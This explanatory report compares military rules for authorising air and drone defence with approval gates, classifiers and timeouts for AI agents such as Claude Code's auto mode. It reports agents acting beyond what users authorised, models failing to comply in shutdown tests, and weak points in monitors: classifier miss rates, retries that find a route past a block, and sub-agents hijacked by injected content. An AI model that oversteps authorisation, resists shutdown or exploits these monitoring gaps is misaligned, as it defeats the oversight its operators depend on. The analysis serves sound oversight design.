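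The machine's apparent clear win came under conditions that favoured it. The attacks came from scripted templates, and the monitor had a complete record of the agent's actions and the user's restrictions in a form it could check. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor caught 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. The block also stopped every action that the monitor could not assess, and the agent finished only 77% of its harmless tasks. Like the outside stops described earlier, the block does not depend on the model complying, and some models have failed to comply in shutdown tests.

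### Rules that people set in advance

If people decide badly when a prompt appears, having them decide beforehand might help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven were "overreach", meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

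One group approved or refused every action. For another, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The remaining participants set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own standing rules |
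|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The standing rules did worst and, counting the time spent writing them, saved little or no time over approving every action. This was because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask". Only 16 were "never", and these blocked all 31 cases of overreach that they covered. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

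An "ask" rule defers the decision, so it does not count as pre-authorisation. Similarly, a captain who tells the morning watch to call him about every contact has delegated nothing, however carefully he words the order. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether firm advance rules work, but it is good evidence that people are reluctant to write such rules when left to themselves.

It is less clear why people with rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw at the prompts, compared with 40% among those who reviewed every action. Part of the gap may be selection, because people who strongly objected to an action might have banned it beforehand and never seen the prompt. But selection cannot explain why more overreach went ahead in total. Perhaps people who have already written rules feel that they have done the careful part, though Yan did not test this.

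Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed, or adding $12 of travel insurance. Participants who approved these actions may have wanted them. But the pattern also held for less welcome actions. Among participants who saw a prompt under their own rules, 48% let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, compared with 21% of those asked to approve every action. Yan also recruited some later participants only for the rules group, so assignment was not fully random. The difference between standing rules and model review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

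Firm rules would require software to recognise which actions they cover, and it can make mistakes. In the simulated day, recognition was perfect because Yan had sorted the actions by hand. In a separate test on real tools, an AI classifier missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of those the rule did not cover.

### When to look, and when to leave the agent alone

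A veto is useful only if the supervisor is watching at the right moment. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people work with commercial agents. Some of the agents let the user take control at any time. Six of the eight people said this left them unsure when to check, so they either watched constantly or missed things.

Zhou and colleagues instead have the agent stop at chosen points and ask whether its work so far is correct. If it isn't, the user finds the first wrong step and the agent redoes everything from there. Frequent checks waste the user's time but leave less work to redo after an error. The best spacing depends on how reliable each step is. Even small error rates add up, so an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. An algorithm finds the checkpoints that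 minimise the expected total time.

In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with these checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end. Checkpoints shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle. They lengthened tasks by 4.5% when it went wrong near the end, where the final check would soon have caught the error anyway.

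The overall time saving of 13.5% probably overstates the benefit of checkpoints, because every task in the comparison contained an error, and a checkpoint can only add time to a run without errors. But Zhou and colleagues measured only time. If an agent deletes files or sends emails, an early check can also prevent harm that redoing the task would not repair.

However, an error is not always a reason to step in. *When to Intervene?* (2026) analysed 1,403 errors by agents that were browsing the web or editing documents and spreadsheets. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help. Someone who halted the agent at every error would have stopped it unnecessarily about half the time, and many of those halts would be wrongful interrupts as this report uses the term. Waiting to see whether the agent recovers makes sense when the error is a wrong cell in a spreadsheet, but much less sense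 when the agent has emailed the spreadsheet to a stranger.

### Practice, false alarms and reflex approval

The driving studies found that practice makes people faster, but that result is not reassuring for alarms that are usually false. A driver who takes over and avoids a crash learns that the signal matters. A reviewer who opens fifty alerts and finds only harmless jobs learns to expect false alarms, and may well answer the next alert more slowly, or quickly but without reading it.

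The second reaction is reflex approval, which already worries agent designers. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work, including a field experiment, that found people approving consent prompts by reflex. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise described clicking through familiar prompts from AI agents and skipping review when time was short. A one-second approval may therefore look like efficient oversight in a company's records when nobody has read the request.

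Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, as were half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach. Agents in ordinary offices don't misbehave this often. Participants met a bad request every minute or two, which gave them good reason to stay alert, and many still missed them. People who meet one a month would probably miss a larger share.

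### What laboratories leave out

Long quiet periods are hard to reproduce in an experiment. Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, Zhou and colleagues' about 15 and Yan's about 11, whereas a watch officer or duty manager may go months between real emergencies. Testing people during their ordinary work is one way to study such periods. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends that companies occasionally add a faulty proposal to a reviewer's queue, blocked from taking effect, and record whether the reviewer notices. The same records would show how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject the agent's proposals.

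Real stakes are harder to reproduce in an experiment. Yan's participants received $10 each and the agent used no real accounts, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers received nothing. It isn't clear which way this biases the results, because someone responsible for a real database might read more carefully but might also be more afraid of halting an important job without cause. Inquiries into real incidents are a better source than any simulator on how crews act when they believe a missile is about to hit them. The crew of the USS Vincennes, for example, believed they were under attack when they shot down an airliner in 1988.

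The driving and agent studies did not test the chain of command because they gave the whole decision to one person. No participant had to find a superior, explain the situation and wait for an answer. A laboratory could measure these steps cheaply by putting the stop button in one room and the person who may authorise its use in another, connected by telephone.

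## Military rules and default settings for air and drone defence

Armed forces settle part of the chain of command before any threat appears, by writing down what an air defence crew may fire at without asking. In US and NATO forces, the main such rule is the weapons control status. US joint doctrine defines three levels:

- Under *weapons hold*, a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
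- Under *weapons tight*, a crew may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile.
- Under *weapons free*, a crew may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly.

### One aircraft under three orders

Suppose a missile battery detects an aircraft 100 kilometres away, just within range. The aircraft is flying towards the battery, follows no known flight plan and gives no transponder reply to the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. It could be an enemy bomber or a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

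Under weapons free, the crew may fire immediately. Under weapons tight, they first need evidence that the aircraft is hostile, such as radar emissions that only enemy aircraft produce, or a report from a fighter pilot who has seen it. A silent transponder is not normally enough. Under weapons hold, they may fire only if headquarters orders it or the aircraft attacks.

| What the crew know | Hold | Tight | Free |
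|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is friendly | No | No | No |
| Nothing certain | No | No | May fire |
| It is hostile but is not attacking them | Only on order | May fire | May fire |
| It is attacking them | May fire | May fire | May fire |

Weapons hold is the only setting that requires the crew to wait for permission to fire. Under weapons tight, they must wait until they have identified an aircraft as hostile, so calling a superior helps only if the superior knows something they don't. If they never manage to identify the aircraft, they may shoot it down under weapons free but must let it pass under weapons tight.

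The commander responsible for air defence across an area sets the status and can set it separately for aeroplanes, helicopters, drones and ballistic missiles. For example, a battery can be free to fire at ballistic missiles while it holds fire on aeroplanes. Subordinate commanders may generally make the status stricter for their own units, but not looser.

Doctrine also distinguishes two methods of control. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters must approve each engagement, which puts a human in the loop above the crew. Under decentralised control, crews fire as their weapons control status allows, while headquarters monitors them and steps in to forbid a shot or assign a target. If a battery loses contact with headquarters, it operates alone under the rules already in force. A battery cut off under weapons hold can defend itself but cannot receive an order to fire at anything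 else.

A similar phrase, *hold fire*, is an emergency order to stop shooting at a particular target and, where possible, destroy any missiles already on their way to it. *Cease engagement* also stops the firing sequence but lets missiles in flight continue. Air defenders thus have separate commands for cancelling an action already under way and for letting it finish, a choice that a stop button on an AI agent rarely offers.

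### How far self-defence limits the delay

No weapons control status takes away the right of self-defence. The US standing rules of engagement give every unit commander the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or a demonstrated intention to commit one. So even under weapons hold, a crew under attack does not need permission to defend itself.

By then, the crew may have lost most of the available time. Suppose the unidentified aircraft flies at 250 metres a second and launches a missile at the battery from 25 kilometres away. Under weapons free, the crew would have had five minutes to shoot down the aircraft before the launch. Under weapons hold, if they wait for the launch, they would have 50 seconds to hit a smaller, faster target travelling at 500 metres a second.

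The rules allow air defence crews to act before an aircraft launches a weapon if it shows hostile intent, for instance by aiming a fire-control radar at them. This again requires judgement, because intent is harder to recognise than a launch. Crews can also shoot down the wrong aircraft on grounds of self-defence, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they mistook an airliner for an attacker.

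On the warship in the earlier example, the right of self-defence would not have removed the delay. The right belongs to the ship as a unit, so the ship needs no permission from the fleet, but its captain decides who aboard may exercise it. US captains can delegate the release of weapons to the officer running the combat information centre, where the crew follow the radar picture. If the captain has not delegated it, someone still has to find the captain.

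Self-defence also gives a unit little authority to protect others. US rules extend it to other American forces nearby, but defending an ally's troops or a city may need separate authority. Self-defence does not clearly cover a drone that only takes photographs, so it did not settle the dispute over drones at American bases.

### What Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx do without an order

A crew with permission to fire may still be too slow, so some weapons can fire by themselves. Three American systems show how their settings work.

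Aegis links a warship's radars, computers and missiles. Its crew can write rules, called doctrine statements, that set how the computer treats a target based on its speed, height, course and identity. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes a range of modes, most of which require a person to act before a missile leaves the ship. In Auto-Special mode, the ship launches missiles at targets that match the preset rules unless someone intervenes.

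Patriot is a land-based missile system with a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that ships use as a last defence against missiles. It searches for targets, uses their speed and course to assess whether they threaten the ship, fires, and checks whether it needs to keep firing. It does not query transponders to check whether a target is friendly.

| System and mode | If nobody acts | What a person can do |
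|---|---|---|
| Aegis, semi-automatic modes | It prepares a shot but does not fire | Approve the launch |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | It fires at targets that match the preset rules | Cancel an engagement or turn a key that blocks launches |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | It recommends a shot but does not fire | Approve the launch |
| Patriot, automatic | It fires at targets it classifies as threats | Stop the engagement |
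| Phalanx, manual | It tracks the target but does not fire | Order it to fire |
| Phalanx, automatic | It fires at targets it classifies as threats | Order it to hold fire |

The manual and semi-automatic modes put an approval gate on the weapon, while the automatic modes make it an automatic interrupt with a human on the loop. The crew choose the mode before the attack, and a capable weapon in the wrong mode may do nothing. The frigate Stark had its Phalanx on standby when two missiles hit the ship in 1987.

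The time an operator has for a veto runs from when they can see what the computer is about to do until stopping it no longer helps. None of these systems has a setting for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* puts the supervisory windows of Aegis and Patriot in the "low single-digit seconds". The organisation campaigns for limits on AI weapons and gives no source for that figure, so it is a rough indication at best.

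Phalanx crews have similarly little time, because the gun is effective only to about 1.5 kilometres. A missile covers that distance in five seconds at 300 metres a second, and in just over two at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. The average driver in the take-over studies needed 2.7 seconds to grab the wheel. Phalanx begins tracking a target before it comes within range, which gives the crew a little longer, but hardly enough to investigate what the target is.

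A longer-range interceptor may give the crew more time to catch a mistake. If it flies for 20 seconds and they can order it to destroy itself, they have those 20 seconds to call off the shot. But if they abort a good shot, they may have no time left to fire another.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, permits all of these modes. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and it does not define "appropriate", so the level can differ between a gun that shoots at missiles and a drone that searches for vehicles to attack.

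The directive is more specific about design. Developers have to test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or refer it back to an operator. A commander's advance approval of an attack in one valley in the morning therefore does not extend to an attack in the next valley that night.

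Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against time-critical attacks, or against saturation attacks, in which more missiles arrive at once than a crew could handle one by one. The exemption covers only weapons that target objects, not people. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirement for human judgement, so the exemption removes a stage of review without allowing them more autonomy in combat.

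Critics find the directive's central phrase too loose. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that an operator who glances at a recommendation before approving it could satisfy the directive, as could a system that fires without approval. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, treats the directive as current policy but says it "describes a requirement without supplying a mechanism". In his view, nothing built into a typical system ensures that anyone exercises judgement before it acts.

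### American bases that could not act against drones

Military bases in the United States operate under restrictive peacetime rules for stopping drones. Section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code allows the armed forces to protect "certain facilities and assets" from unmanned aircraft, so a base commander has to determine whether the base counts as one of these "covered" places.

In January 2026, the Defense Department's Inspector General reported on ten sites where drones had intruded. According to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon gives base commanders more control on countering drones*, investigators found that several of the sites had no "covered" designation, which left them with limited or no means of responding. The designation typically went to special operations, nuclear and explosives sites. Some leaders did not know whether their facilities were covered, and the services had no common policy.

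At a base without the designation, the authorisation delay could last until somebody designated it, however quickly the guards spotted the drone or reached their commander. Policy at the time allowed them to shoot down a drone that posed a "direct threat". Filming the runway did not count as one, so a drone might finish filming before the guards were allowed to shoot it down.

These findings are good evidence that the rules confused people and restricted what they could do, but weaker evidence of how much harm resulted. The investigators chose sites that had already had intrusions, so the share of uncovered sites among them is a poor guide to the share among all bases. The published account also gives no count of the drones that guards could have stopped with wider authority, or of the harmless ones they would have shot down by mistake.

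On 8 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed new guidance for the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name). It replaced about ten earlier memoranda, according to the department's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* (C-UAS stands for "counter-unmanned aircraft systems"). The guidance leaves local commanders to decide when to act against drones that threaten the department's airspace.

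The department announced the guidance on 26 January 2026 through Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which it had created the year before to coordinate drone defence. Three of the changes affect who may act and when. Fletcher reported in *Military Times* that the guidance removed the "fence-line" limit on where commanders could respond and classed every unauthorised flight near a base as a surveillance threat. Commanders may also judge a threat from the "totality of circumstances" instead of waiting for one specific sign.

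Under the guidance, the civilian heads of the services can now designate covered facilities based on risk and delegate that power to their service chiefs, according to Smith (2026) in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*. Base commanders had 60 days to issue local procedures. Fletcher adds that bases must hold regular counter-drone drills, which might show how long a commander takes to decide.

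These changes let commanders act in more situations without asking a superior, but they do not necessarily pre-authorise the guard holding the jammer. If a base's procedures require the guard to telephone the commander first, part of the delay remains inside the base, as it did on the warship.

A broader class also includes more harmless objects. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion column on the new policy, recounts that laser shots near El Paso in February 2026 hit party balloons, and that the authorities closed the airspace. This one incident does not show that the new guidance caused the mistake, but it does show that a wrongful interrupt can affect much more than its target, since closing an airport affects thousands of people.

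Less destructive weapons could reduce the harm from mistaken shootdowns. The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, wants "low-collateral" interceptors, including net guns, at every US installation. A net that brings down a hobbyist's drone by mistake does less damage than a missile or a bullet, which makes it easier to justify letting the defence system act without human approval. In November, several agencies signed an agreement on countering drones, which Vincent (2026) reported under the headline *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*.

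### Faster approval of equipment

A base that has permission to stop a drone also needs a working device to do it. Before the base can use a jammer, officials must clear the jammer's software to connect to military networks, assign it radio frequencies and review its safety and legality. Hegseth signed a memorandum to shorten these approvals on 28 September 2026, and the department announced it on 2 October. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, a spokesperson told Vincent (2026) that the task force would not tolerate "a slow-moving bureaucracy" when drones move so fast.

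The slow bureaucracy concerns equipment approval. According to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the memorandum does not change the rules for using counter-drone systems in operations, including those under section 130i, so commanders who needed permission to engage a drone before the memorandum still needed it afterwards.

| | Fielding approval | Permission to engage |
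|---|---|---|
| The question | May this base have and use this type of jammer? | May the crew jam this drone? |
| Typical delay | Days to months | Seconds to minutes, or no permission at all |
| Main 2026 change | October memorandum | January guidance |

The memorandum sets a department-wide process for network approvals, intended to cut the time they take from months to days or weeks. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

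It also requires whoever made the request to notify the secretary's office if an official has not answered after 30 days. The equipment remains unapproved in the meantime. Software designers can handle unanswered prompts in the same way, with an approval gate that asks again after a timeout.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* also lists the principle that officials should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force. This addresses a real imbalance, because officials may be blamed for an accident if they approve a faulty jammer, but if they delay a good one, they seldom hear about the drone it would have stopped. But it could create the opposite imbalance if approvals do not also require a signed explanation.

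Hegseth then issued a "corrected copy" dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that under this version officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction was administrative. It removed references to a particular deputy general counsel and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser, so it gives no reason to think that the rules on engagement changed in November.

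The effect on bases is still unknown. Engagement authority makes little difference at a base with no jammer. If approvals become faster, more commanders will have a device to use, and the time they take to decide whether to use it will matter more.

### NATO's move from air policing to air defence

NATO faces a similar problem with more governments involved. Since 1961, its peacetime routine has been *air policing*, in which fighters wait on alert and take off within minutes to identify and intercept an intruder. This readiness setting was designed for crewed aircraft. A pilot needs time to identify an intruder, and an attack drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres in ten minutes. The drone can also be too small and slow for a fighter to intercept easily.

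On the night of 9 September 2025, almost two dozen Russian drones entered Poland. NATO responded with Eastern Sentry, an operation that added aircraft, ships and ground-based defences along its eastern border. In March 2026, General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, testified to the US Senate that the alliance was rewriting its standing air defence plan (DefenseScoop, *NATO rewriting integrated air defense plans for the first time in decades*, 2026). Altman (2026) reported in *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* that NATO's air commander was putting the new plan into effect by 15 September.

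Volný's Czech article *Střela za víc než milion dolarů na dron za desítky tisíc* describes the plan as a move from air policing to full air defence. Fighters remain on alert, but ground and naval missile systems, early-warning aircraft and counter-drone equipment join them under one command network covering every direction. A NATO official quoted in Adevărul's Romanian report *NATO trece de la poliție aeriană la un nou sistem de apărare* adds mobile gun teams and helicopters. More sensors should leave more time for decisions, and a gun team already on the drone's route does not have to wait for a jet.

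The air commander, Lieutenant General Hinds, says that NATO is "on the wrong side of the cost curve". An attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while the missile an F-16 fires at it costs more than a million. The alliance is therefore turning to cheaper weapons, such as a laser-guided rocket. One F-15E can carry 42 of them. Firing one of these rockets at a false alarm wastes much less money than firing a missile, but hitting a civilian aircraft by mistake would be just as terrible with either weapon.

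None of this determines who may give the order to fire. NATO members set restrictions, known as *caveats*, on how and where others may use their weapons. A battery lent by one country may therefore need that country's permission for a shot that the battery beside it can take at once. *Sense, Make Sense, Act*, an article from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, says that one purpose of the rewrite is to align national plans with the alliance's.

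A separate proposal would give Grynkewich more authority. The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO mulls elevating command authority to shoot down drones*, relaying a June report in Politico, says he could move equipment and set alert levels without formal approval each time. DroneXL (2026) says the proposal targets the caveats. Allies expected to approve it at a July summit in Ankara, but the start of the new plan in September does not show that they did.

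A higher alert level does not give a crew permission to fire. It can put them in their seats with the radar on and missiles ready, which saves minutes, but they must still wait for an answer if their government requires a call to the capital before they shoot.

### Whether command can be exercised in advance

A weapons-free order and Aegis's Auto-Special mode both let a person authorise firing in advance. People who study autonomous weapons disagree about whether that person is still in control when the weapon fires.

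In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) argues that people can exercise command in advance. She reasons that trained reflexes can become faster but careful reasoning cannot. If weapons act faster than people can reason, a person kept at the controls will either act on reflex or make no decision at all. People can, however, take responsibility for something they set in motion earlier, as a gardener who plants in spring feels responsible for the harvest six months later.

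Devitt proposes an *advance control directive*, modelled on the advance care directive in which a patient records which treatments to give or withhold if they can no longer decide. A commander would write one in advance for an autonomous system that will act too fast to supervise or while out of contact. It would set out which missions and actions the commander authorises, in what terrain and weather, what the system must record, and who is responsible for which functions.

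Before signing a pre-authorisation, the commander would have to work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, slowing down fast events so that they could discuss each decision. If anyone withheld relevant facts, the commander's consent would be defective, as a misinformed patient's would be. This form of pre-authorisation would demand much more than telling the morning watch to fire at anything fast and low.

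The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a stricter view, which Devitt describes and then answers. The ICRC calls for effective supervision of autonomous weapons, with people able to intervene and deactivate them in time, and for a ban on those that target people. It mainly worries that users cannot reliably anticipate or limit what an autonomous weapon will do.

In a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and colleagues explain that the laws of war require attackers to judge whether a target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether to call off an attack if circumstances change. These judgements depend on the situation at the time, so one made earlier can become wrong even if nobody made a mistake. They therefore recommend limits on what an autonomous weapon can target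 and on how long and where it can operate, together with human supervision.

Devitt replies that timely intervention is not always possible. If a missile arrives in five seconds, an officer who has rehearsed similar attacks for weeks and set the weapon's limits has exercised more judgement than one who first encounters such an attack as it happens. Supporters of the ICRC's view can answer that the officer's judgement was about imagined attacks, and the real one may include something nobody imagined.

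The medical evidence partly supports the ICRC. Devitt concedes that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course that patient and doctor discussed, and she warns that war is at least as unpredictable. She argues that a machine, unlike a patient's illness, can be restricted to a few functions and will not revise the agreement. But this makes only the machine more predictable, not the enemy or nearby civilians, who have agreed to nothing. Restricting the machine also does not change the fact that a commander's directive puts other people's lives at risk, whereas a patient's mainly risks the patient's own.

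The two sides are closer on missile defence in practice than their principles suggest. Devitt claims only that any justified autonomous weapon should have a directive, not that all autonomous weapons are acceptable. The SIPRI and ICRC report recommends limits similar to those on existing missile defences, without requiring a person to approve every shot. The two sides disagree more about a weapon that searches a town for hours, because many civilian vehicles look like military ones, whereas few civilian objects dive at a warship at the speed of sound.

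Oktenli objects that a system acts without authority in practice if it finishes an action before the supervising human could have intervened. The commander then "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". He wants a mechanism outside the AI that pauses before a high-stakes action and aborts it if no authorisation arrives. Devitt could answer that a commander who signed a directive did own the decision. Oktenli's stronger point is that individually permitted steps can add up to something nobody approved, and a directive that lists permitted actions may not cover this.

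His default of inaction suits his example, an armed drone about to strike near civilian infrastructure. But a ship's defensive gun with the same default would abort the interception and let the missile through. Americans for Responsible Innovation tries to allow for this difference. It proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the shot, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for systems that intercept incoming munitions.

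The organisation derives the five seconds largely from studies of drivers, who begin to understand a situation after about three seconds and gain little after seven. Working out whether a radar contact is an airliner is harder than understanding a traffic situation, so five seconds may be enough to press a button but not to discover a mistake. A more serious weakness is that the exemption depends on the computer identifying the target correctly. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as a missile, so the exemption would have applied even though that shot especially needed checking.

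An advance directive is open to the same error, and it can also go out of date. Suppose that at dawn, in empty ocean, the captain tells the watch to fire at anything fast and low on a collision course. By noon the ship is off a coast where airliners descend towards an airport and a friendly carrier is landing its jets. The order is now dangerous, but it remains in force until someone remembers to cancel it.

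## Default settings and legal powers for stopping AI agents

Software settings can go out of date, as the captain's dawn order did. A developer might turn off an agent's approval prompts in the morning, while it works on a test project, then point it at the company's live database after lunch with the prompts still off.

### Four permission modes

By default, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval before running a command or changing a file on a developer's computer. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

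Users can reduce the number of requests in several ways. They can list actions that the agent may always take, such as running a tool that tidies code. They can switch on auto mode, in which a separate AI model, the *classifier*, allows or blocks each action for them. Or they can start the program with the "dangerously skip permissions" option, which removes every request.

| Mode | If nobody answers | What can stop the agent once it runs |
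|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The agent waits | The user refuses the next request or closes the program |
| Allow listed actions | Listed actions go ahead and the rest wait | The same, but listed actions give the user nothing to refuse |
| Delegate to a classifier | The classifier allows or blocks the action | Repeated blocks halt the agent, or the user closes the program |
| Ask nothing | Everything goes ahead | The user closes the program, or a control outside it cuts the agent off |

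All four modes take effect before a command starts. If the agent in the earlier example had issued a single command to delete everything in a folder, one approval would have covered all 13,500 files. The agent would not have reached another prompt until the command finished, so the engineer would have had to interrupt the command.

A developer can also run the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the damage the agent can do in any permission mode. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but a lot of work, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

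Allow lists are the simplest form of pre-authorisation, and they can be far too broad. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, addresses this in its guidance for companies that build agents, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. It recommends tying each standing approval to a specific command, type of parameter or resource, and making it easy to revoke. Riskier actions should either not qualify for standing approval or need fresh confirmation at set intervals, which gives the approver a reason to check whether circumstances have changed.

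### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions in the first tier run without a check. They include using tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and whatever the user's own rules allow. But when auto mode starts, it drops user rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules is incomplete.

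The second tier covers changes to files inside the project folder. These also skip the classifier, because programmers normally keep their projects under version control, which lets them review or undo an edit. Version control protects only the files that have been added to it.

All other actions, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder, fall into the third tier and go to the classifier. A quick filter, instructed to block if in doubt, first gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags the action, the same model reconsiders it, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested both arrangements on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions; 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised; and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

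| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic chose the full process, even though it misses more harmful actions than the quick filter alone. In a session of 500 actions, the quick filter alone would block about 42 harmless ones, compared with two for the full process. Users who are interrupted 42 times may well go back to skipping permissions.

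The 17% represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, which leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. Anthropic was also testing its own product on its own staff. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another model could do better or worse.

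Anthropic says that auto mode is a big improvement for people who were skipping permissions, but arguably a step back for those who carefully review every action. Perhaps few people review that carefully. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests, depending on the prompt. The experiment tested different actions, so it does not show whether people or the classifier would do better on the same task, but it gives little reason to assume that a human reviewer would miss fewer than the classifier's 17%.

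In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which the user did not ask for. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised, but says that it has found no rewording of the instructions that fixes the problem without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit.

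The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence its decisions, and instructions that an attacker hides in a web page do not reach it directly. But the classifier's input does not always show where the agent got a detail. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the input does not show whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

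### What happens after a block

When the program blocks an action, the agent keeps running. It receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than get around the restriction, so after a mistaken block the agent usually has to retry only once. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running unattended, with no screen for asking anyone, the program ends the process instead.

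Each check is thus an approval gate where software replaces the reviewer, and the limit on blocks is an automatic interrupt. That interrupt rarely goes off without cause because the checks rarely block harmless actions. A harmless agent would need about 5,000 actions to reach 20 mistaken blocks at a rate of 0.4%, but only about 235 at the quick filter's rate of 8.5%.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, because a classifier that has caught one dangerous deletion will probably catch the next, but an agent looking for another route may find one that looks less harmful. Anthropic's published rates are for single actions, so they do not show how often repeated attempts succeed.

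Agents can also start other agents, called *sub-agents*, and pass work to them. A sub-agent treats the main agent's instructions as though they came from the user, so an unauthorised task looks authorised to it. The classifier therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over, and can refuse it. It also checks the sub-agent's commands as they come up, and reviews the full history at the end in case something the sub-agent read had hijacked it. The final review can only attach a warning to the results, because the sub-agent has already acted.

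### When the reviewer is away

Developers using Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building agents, can have proposed actions checked in two ways. The agent can pause before a particular function and show the user its name and settings for a yes-or-no answer, or it can return the whole proposed call to the developer's application, which can change it, reject it or refer it to a person. AWS leaves time limits to the application in both cases. Anthropic decided in advance what Claude Code does when it is running unattended, but Bedrock customers have to decide this for their own agents, and those who forget will still have a default without knowing what it is.

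For companies whose reviewers are not the agent's users, AWS suggests a workflow that pauses, notifies a reviewer and starts a timer. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the workflow sends the request to a second reviewer or a manager, or applies a safe default, typically blocking the action. AWS lists omitting the time limit as a common mistake, because the agent then stalls for as long as the reviewer is away.

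As a hypothetical example, suppose two reviewers each have ten minutes to respond and are each available 80% of the time. If their absences are unrelated, 4% of requests will reach the fallback, and none will wait longer than 20 minutes. If their absences overlap, for example because they go to lunch together, up to 20% will reach it. This suggests that a second reviewer in another office or time zone is more useful than one at the next desk.

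Blocking is a sensible fallback when an agent asks to delete something, but a poor one when a security agent asks to disable a stolen account, because the thief stays logged in while the request waits. AWS advises companies to rank requests by the type of action and by warning signs such as an unusual hour or location. Neither criterion measures the harm caused by waiting, so a company that follows the advice literally could give both requests the same time limit.

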